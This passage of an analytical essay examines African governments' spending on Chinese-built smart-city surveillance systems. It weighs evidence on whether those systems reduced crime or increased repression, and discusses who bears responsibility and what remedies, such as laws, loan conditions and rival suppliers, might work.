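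The total is an incomplete sum. A footnote to the institute's press text, published as IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), explains that governments often keep such spending secret, that two of the 11 countries had no figures at all, and that the public accounts of the other nine had gaps. Ozibo (2026), in *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment*, listed the report's figures by country. The table adds the cost per camera and the largest contract that other sources identify:

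| Country | Spending, $ million | Cameras | Dollars per camera | Largest known contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 | ZTE, $470 million |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 | Huawei, $455 million |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 | Safaricom with Huawei, $170 million |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 | ZTE, $210 million |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 | Huawei, $126 million |
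| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 | – |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 | – |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 | – |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | not given | – | – |
| Algeria | not given | 5,000 | – | – |
| Rwanda | not given | 849 | – | – |

The nine spending figures add up to $1.93 billion, slightly less than Ozibo's total of $2.1 billion. The cost per camera in Senegal is more than thirty times that in Egypt, so the governments must have bought very different things, or the figures must cover different parts of the bill. The IDS footnote describes the money as spending on "facial recognition and car tracking technologies", but some of it went on ordinary police communications, since the Kenyan and Zambian projects also included police radio networks.

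Estimates differ even for a single country. An earlier study, described in the Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending 1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*, put Zambia's spending at more than $250 million, while the new study puts it at $210 million. The lower figure matches the price in ZTE's contract, and the higher one is close to the project's total cost. Either figure can be right, but a sum that adds one country's contract price to another's total cost is hard to interpret.

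The published figures don't divide the spending by company, but the contracts in the table allow a rough estimate. The Mauritian project is Huawei-backed and cost $455 million, according to Shinn (2023). With the Kenyan and Ugandan contracts, projects linked to Huawei total about $750 million, or 39 percent of the nine-country total. Some of that money went to other firms, such as Safaricom in Kenya. ZTE's contracts in Nigeria and Zambia total $680 million, or 35 percent, if the IDS figures refer to those contracts, as the matching amounts suggest. The remaining $500 million or so has no identified supplier. Huawei therefore did not receive all of the $2 billion, and its share may well be less than half.

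The IDS footnote does not limit the $2 billion total to Chinese equipment, although CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent* describes it as spending on Chinese-built systems. South Korean and Russian suppliers each sold to three of the 11 countries, and the American company Honeywell supplied a safe-city package to Egypt. IDS found that the vast majority of the systems were Chinese and that all 11 countries had Chinese suppliers, as Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reported. But the study set out to map Chinese surveillance, so it was unlikely to include countries that had bought no Chinese systems. Malawi, which had turned down a Chinese package according to the earlier IDS study, was not among the 11.

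The largest sums are also a poor guide to how much surveillance takes place. Nigeria heads the list, probably because of the ZTE network that had yielded so little. Mauritius, which Feldstein classed as a liberal democracy, is second, but Kasenally (2022), in *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius*, described the project there as the product of an "opaque, irregular process".

### Did crime fall?

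Huawei's best-known claim for its African systems is that crime fell by 46 percent from 2014 to 2015 in the parts of Nairobi and Mombasa they covered. ITWeb Africa's *ICT collaboration adds layer of safety to Nairobi, Mombasa* attributed the figure to the Kenya Police annual report. It also quoted Dean Yu, the head of Huawei Kenya, as saying that criminals now saw the cameras and asked themselves whether to go ahead.

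Hillman and McCalpin checked the claim against the National Police Service's figures. Crime had fallen by less than the claimed 46 percent in Nairobi and had risen slightly in Mombasa. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed.

The police figures are for whole cities, while Huawei's claim is only about the areas with cameras, so both could be true. If a quarter of Nairobi's crime took place in those areas, and crime fell by 46 percent there and stayed level elsewhere, the city's total would fall by only 11.5 percent. The claim is harder to believe for Mombasa, because crime would have had to rise enough in the rest of the city to cancel out a sharp fall near the cameras. The cameras may have moved crime a few streets away without reducing it.

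Other claims by Huawei are impossible to check. One company presentation described an unnamed "XX Safe City" where violent crime had fallen by 15 percent, police response times had dropped from 10 minutes to 4.5, and "citizen satisfaction" had risen from 60.2 to 98.3 percent. Huawei gave no place, period or source for these numbers.

Recorded crime is an imperfect measure because better radios and faster responses may encourage people to report more crimes. A rise in Nairobi's figures therefore doesn't prove that the system failed. The same problem affects figures from Pakistan. Feldstein writes in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that the government put 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, yet total crime in Punjab stayed flat or rose over the next several years. That total covers the whole province, so it might not show a fall in Lahore. Feldstein also quotes the political scientist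 Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms outside China "thin to nonexistent".

The IDS researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime in the 11 countries. They also reported that court records did not show a significant number of prosecutions secured with surveillance footage. These records are useful evidence because police in Uganda had defended their cameras as a way to make up for a shortage of detectives. But footage can help without being used in court, for example if it leads police to a suspect who then confesses.

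The systems cost an average of $240 million per country and had been running for five to ten years, so a fall in crime of anything like 46 percent across whole cities should have been visible by 2026. A reduction of a few percent could have gone unnoticed, so the lack of compelling evidence does not show that the systems had no effect.

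## Do these exports make governments more repressive, and who is responsible?

A government that becomes more repressive after buying surveillance equipment might have done so without it. For example, a president who expects protests may order cameras and arrest critics in the same year. Comparing governments that bought the equipment with those that didn't would then wrongly attribute arrests to the equipment when the president had already planned them. Researchers instead have to estimate how repressive the same government would have been without the equipment.

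### Huawei and repression online

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), by the American political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, is the most direct attempt to test whether these exports make governments more repressive. It uses AidData's records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Most of this money went to things other than cameras, with communications projects accounting for about 90 percent and energy projects for most of the rest.

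The data also miss some of Africa's largest camera projects. Uganda's $126 million contract of 2019 came too late to be included, and Carter and Carter instead describe a much smaller system in Kampala, with 20 cameras at 10 locations. The Mauritian Safe City cannot be in the data at its full value, because it alone cost more than the $391 million recorded for Indonesia, the highest total for any country.

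The study used a method called generalized synthetic control to estimate what buyers would have done without Huawei. The method identifies trends that non-buying countries share and measures how strongly each buyer followed them before its purchase. It then uses those trends to project what the buyer would have done after that date and compares the projection with what happened.

Suppose repression scores in non-buying autocracies rise by 0.2 points over five years, while country A's score rises by 0.3, or one and a half times as much. Country A then signs with Huawei. Over the next five years the non-buyers' scores rise by another 0.4, so the method predicts a rise of 0.6 in country A. If its score actually rises by 1.0, the estimated effect is 0.4. Simply subtracting the non-buyers' rise would give 0.6, which is too high because country A was already on a steeper path. The model is

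Y_it = β_it·Treated_it + δX_it + λ_i·f_t + ε_it

where Y_it is the repression score of country i in year t, and Treated_it is 1 from the year of the purchase onward and 0 before it. X_it contains measured factors such as income, protests and coup attempts, and δ is their weight. The shared trend is f_t, and λ_i is how strongly the country follows it (1.5 for country A). The effect of the purchase is β_it, and ε_it is random error.

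The scores come from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate countries' politics. Carter and Carter chose four forms of online repression and ran separate estimates for autocracies and democracies. These are their average effects for transfers of at least $1 million, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | +0.40 (0.09) | +0.08 (0.05) |
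| Internet shutdowns | +0.43 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.14) |
| Monitoring social media | +0.40 (0.17) | +0.20 (0.14) |
| Arrests for political posts | +0.21 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.18) |

All four forms of repression increased in autocracies, and each estimate is about twice its standard error or more, so the increases are unlikely to be due to chance. Carter and Carter put the first three increases at 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and the increase in arrests at about 10 percent. Their figure for blocking looks slightly high, because autocracies average 0.94 on that score and democracies −1.28, and the estimated increase of 0.40 is 18 percent of that 2.22-point gap. The effects tend to grow with time, and ten years after a transfer the increase in shutdowns is about 35 percent of the gap.

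In democracies, the researchers found "no clear or consistent" effect, but their estimates do not rule one out. When transfers as small as $250,000 are counted, blocking in democracies rises by a statistically significant 0.14. The estimated effect on monitoring in democracies is half that in autocracies, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from either the autocracy estimate or zero. The difference in effects between democracies and autocracies is clearest for blocking and shutdowns.

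Carter and Carter argue that courts, independent media and civil society restrain repression in democracies. One example they give is Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient, where the president set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit. Among democracies, Carter and Carter found that shutdowns and monitoring were the most common forms of repression where these restraints were weak.

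They also tested other explanations. One was that experts might assume a country with many Chinese projects spies on its citizens, but Chinese aid and weapons did not raise the scores. Freedom House ratings gave similar results. A placebo test on the years before the purchase found no sign that buyers' scores were already diverging from the model's predictions.

These checks can't rule out the possibility that a government decided to crack down and bought the equipment as part of the same plan. Its scores would look normal until the purchase and rise afterward, even if the equipment did nothing. Carter and Carter call their estimates a lower bound because secret contracts would put some real buyers in the comparison group and shrink the measured effect. That reasoning holds for secret contracts, but a joint decision to buy and repress would push the estimates up.

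The study did not test the effect of cameras. All four outcomes are online, and Carter and Carter could not separate Safe City contracts from other projects. They think Safe City contracts are more likely to help repression than student training is, which is plausible but untested. Their results fit network equipment better than cameras. In 72 countries, researchers have found Huawei devices that can inspect and block internet traffic, and in at least 18 of those countries the devices had been used for censorship. A government can use such a device to block a news site without any street cameras.

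### Who buys surveillance AI from China?

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied a technology closer to Safe City cameras. They collected data on 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021, mainly for facial recognition. They started with the sources used for Feldstein's Carnegie index, then searched company websites and news reports, and had people check each deal. Their analysis covers the 100 largest economies, where China made 238 sales to 83 countries and the United States made 211 to 57.

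Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than autocracies and weak democracies, with an average of 18.2 deals per country against 8.5. But they bought less of it from China, with 1.6 deals against 2.2. Beraja and colleagues compared China's surveillance AI sales with its exports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics, to account for its general trading patterns. After this adjustment, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, though the uncertainty is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed almost no such difference.

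Beraja and colleagues also found that in autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7-percentage-point increase in the chance of buying from China in the same year, or 9 to 10 points after adjusting for national trends and trade. Purchases were not unusually high in the two years before or after. Unrest did not predict purchases from the United States, or purchases by mature democracies. They think this suggests that unrest causes governments to buy. However, their measure of unrest is broad and includes official investigations and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

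This is evidence of a selection problem, in that some governments buy surveillance tools because they already face opposition. Imports of Chinese arms rose at the same times, but Chinese investment in construction did not. These governments therefore seem to have been seeking means of control rather than doing more business with China in general.

Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during years of high unrest also had larger declines in election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. Beraja and colleagues suggest that both the purchases and the decline may result from a government's move toward tighter control, and do not say that one caused the other. Purchases from the United States were associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is less certain. A similar decline with either supplier would suggest that the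 buyer's intentions matter more than anything special about Chinese equipment.

Only 1 of the 21 countries with above-median purchases during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. This is weak evidence because the sample is small. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, the first group would have had one or none about 11 percent of the time.

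Beraja and colleagues found that regime type predicts purchases from China, but Carter and Carter found that it does not once they adjust for other factors. The results probably differ mainly because the studies cover different products. Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition, which is more useful to governments that want to watch their critics. Carter and Carter studied Huawei transfers, which include the phone networks that almost every government needs, and found that they went to populous, poorer countries that already received Chinese aid. Beraja and colleagues also grouped weak democracies with autocracies, unlike Carter and Carter. Finally, Carter and Carter measured the value of Huawei's projects, so one phone network can outweigh dozens of small contracts, while Beraja and colleagues counted whether any Chinese company had made a sale.

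### Is Beijing exporting its model?

One view is that the Chinese government is responsible. It has built the world's most extensive surveillance system at home, finances sales abroad through its state banks, trains foreign officials, and tries to shape international technical standards. On this view, Beijing gains if other governments come to see such surveillance as normal, even if it never orders anyone to spy on an opponent.

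The media scholar Iginio Gagliardone argues in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa* (2020) that Beijing has mostly given African governments what they asked for. Chinese officials have consistently avoided presenting their internet controls as a model for others. The loans don't look like a continental plan either, since almost half of the $6.8 billion in Chinese communications loans to Africa from 2000 to 2016 went to Ethiopia, and only 27 countries received anything. Jason Warner and Toyosi Ajibade reach a similar conclusion in a CSIS commentary, writing that African leaders use Chinese technology for antidemocratic practices "on their own".

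The statistical evidence on Chinese influence is mixed. Carter and Carter found more Huawei transfers in countries that received Chinese aid, but Beraja and colleagues found no link between Chinese aid and surveillance AI. A link should appear if Beijing were using aid to spread facial recognition, but total aid is a crude measure and could miss a loan for one camera project.

Sources disagree about whether Huawei is state-owned. Warner and Ajibade list it among China's state-owned enterprises. Carter and Carter call it "partly state-owned" in their summary but "technically privately held" in the article, adding that it receives large subsidies and faces pressure from the Communist Party. Gagliardone treats it as a private company, unlike ZTE and Hikvision, in which the state has a stake. He argues that such firms pursue profit as Ericsson or Vodafone would, and that their interests sometimes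 conflict with Beijing's.

Who owns the company matters less than whether it could refuse an order from the Chinese state. Bulelani Jili, a researcher on Chinese technology in Africa, points out in DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* that Chinese laws passed since 2015 oblige firms to meet state demands for data and give them little room to appeal. Yet Jili found no evidence from Kenya, South Africa or Uganda that Hikvision had worked with the Chinese state to steal data, and says that similar allegations against Huawei remain unproven. Huawei denies that it could spy on users. Gagliardone notes that the American government also obtained data through American technology companies, as Edward Snowden's leaks showed. Beijing's access to African data is a separate issue from whether an African government uses that data against its own citizens.

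Huawei says that its customers decide how to use its systems. Adam Lane, an executive at Huawei Kenya, said that the company installs and maintains the technology, while police operate it under their own policies and national law. Jili calls this argument reductive because it ignores the company's part in making surveillance possible. The argument is less convincing when a company's staff work alongside the police, as Huawei's did in Uganda, than when the company only delivers the cameras. Huawei and ZTE also advertised centralized control and better policing, so they can hardly claim that they didn't foresee their products being used for surveillance.

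### What African governments want, and what they can run

Jili argues that research has paid too much attention to Chinese motives and too little to African ones. Kenya wanted protection from terrorism, Uganda and South Africa wanted to reduce crime, and all three wanted better digital infrastructure. Kenya hired another Chinese company, Nanjing Les, to put up cameras in Nairobi in 2012, before it bought Huawei's system.

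Ethiopia is the strongest evidence that government demand for surveillance matters. Chinese companies built its telecommunications network with more than $3 billion in Chinese finance. But the US National Security Agency had trained Ethiopian intelligence officers to intercept communications, and the government bought spyware from European companies to watch critics abroad. As Gagliardone observes, an Ethiopian spy could have used American training and European software on a Chinese network. Blocking any one of these suppliers might not have ended the surveillance.

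A government's demand for these systems does not show that its citizens want them, and Jili stresses that officials bought them without public consent. The reasons governments give may also be incomplete. Wakabi, the IDS study's co-editor, told CIVICUS that Senegal and Zambia had spent heavily despite a relatively low threat of terrorism, and that Mozambique had reportedly installed cameras in opposition areas. Crime could still explain some of this, since opposition areas are often cities. Suppliers also influence demand. Warner and Ajibade put Chinese prices at 30 to 40 percent below Western ones, so some governments may want a system only because a cheap one is available.

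Another argument is that many governments can't use the surveillance systems they buy. Warner and Ajibade quote Feldstein's description of smart-city surveillance as a "human capital-intensive enterprise" for which most African governments lack the institutions and resources. Kenya's 2012 system, for example, cost $3.8 million and was finished ten months late. Kenya's auditor-general found that senior staff who went to China to learn the system had spent the visit inspecting parts. Police had not learned to operate the control room, and its manual was in Chinese. Most of the cameras in central Nairobi stopped working within months.

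Poor staffing limits mass surveillance more than it limits the pursuit of a few people. A police force that can't watch 2,000 screens may still find one organizer on a recording, and a vendor can lend engineers for the difficult parts. Better AI also reduces the number of people needed to watch. Internet controls need fewer staff than cameras do, which may be why Carter and Carter found clear effects online while Nairobi's cameras stopped working.

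These explanations can all be partly true. A government that orders abuse bears the most direct responsibility for it. A supplier is more responsible if it knew how the system would be used or helped carry out the abuse, and a lender is more responsible if it financed a system the government could not otherwise have afforded.

### Laws, conditions and rival suppliers

If the problem is what governments do with the equipment, domestic law is the obvious remedy. Wakabi said that none of the 11 countries in the IDS study has a legal framework that can balance security with human rights. According to ADF Magazine, the study also found that none offers citizens adequate redress for surveillance errors, so someone whom police detain after a false face match may have no effective way to complain. Wakabi wants restrictions on facial recognition, independent assessments before a purchase, open procurement,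 and oversight by courts and parliaments.

A privacy law alone does not guarantee protection from state surveillance. Kenya passed a data protection act in 2019, but in 2023 Jili wrote that it was unclear what power the data protection commissioner had over abuses by the state. According to Carter and Carter, Uganda's government ignored its existing privacy protections and passed new laws that gave it more freedom to monitor people. Legal limits work best where courts can enforce them against a president, as in Costa Rica, and worst where the risk of repression is highest.

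Suppliers and lenders could set conditions of their own. A bank could, for example, hold back part of a camera loan until parliament has decided who may search the recordings, or require the system to log every search so that a judge can review it. Chinese lenders have little reason to do this, since aid without political conditions is part of Beijing's appeal. If only one country sets conditions, the buyer may go elsewhere. Gagliardone therefore calls for standards that apply to every company, including Western ones. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data, only IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced limits on such sales.

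Washington has focused on offering alternatives to Huawei. The Biden administration's Digital Transformation with Africa initiative pledged $350 million to $450 million, which Warner and Ajibade called a "paltry sum" compared with China's investments. In September 2026, the US Export-Import Bank lent $99.6 million to Africell, the only American-owned mobile operator in Africa, to buy American and European technology for its network in Angola (ABC News, *Trump administration lends $100M to US-owned cell phone network in Africa*, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington responded that the United States should support development without trying to undermine cooperation between China and Africa (Alper, *Trump administration to lend $100 million to telecoms firm Africell*, 2026).

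The loan pays for mobile networks, not cameras, and Africell does not operate in Kenya, Uganda or Zambia. The loan may ease American fears of Chinese espionage, but it doesn't restrict what Angola's police can do. Jili argues that rival suppliers need to offer affordable help with crime and terrorism as well as warnings about Huawei. Even if they did, a government could use an American or European system to watch its opponents.

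Carter and Carter found that general growth in internet and telephone access did not increase online repression, but they did not compare Huawei's equipment with that of rivals such as Ericsson and Nokia. Without that comparison, their results don't support a change of supplier, because the same governments might be just as repressive with a rival's equipment.
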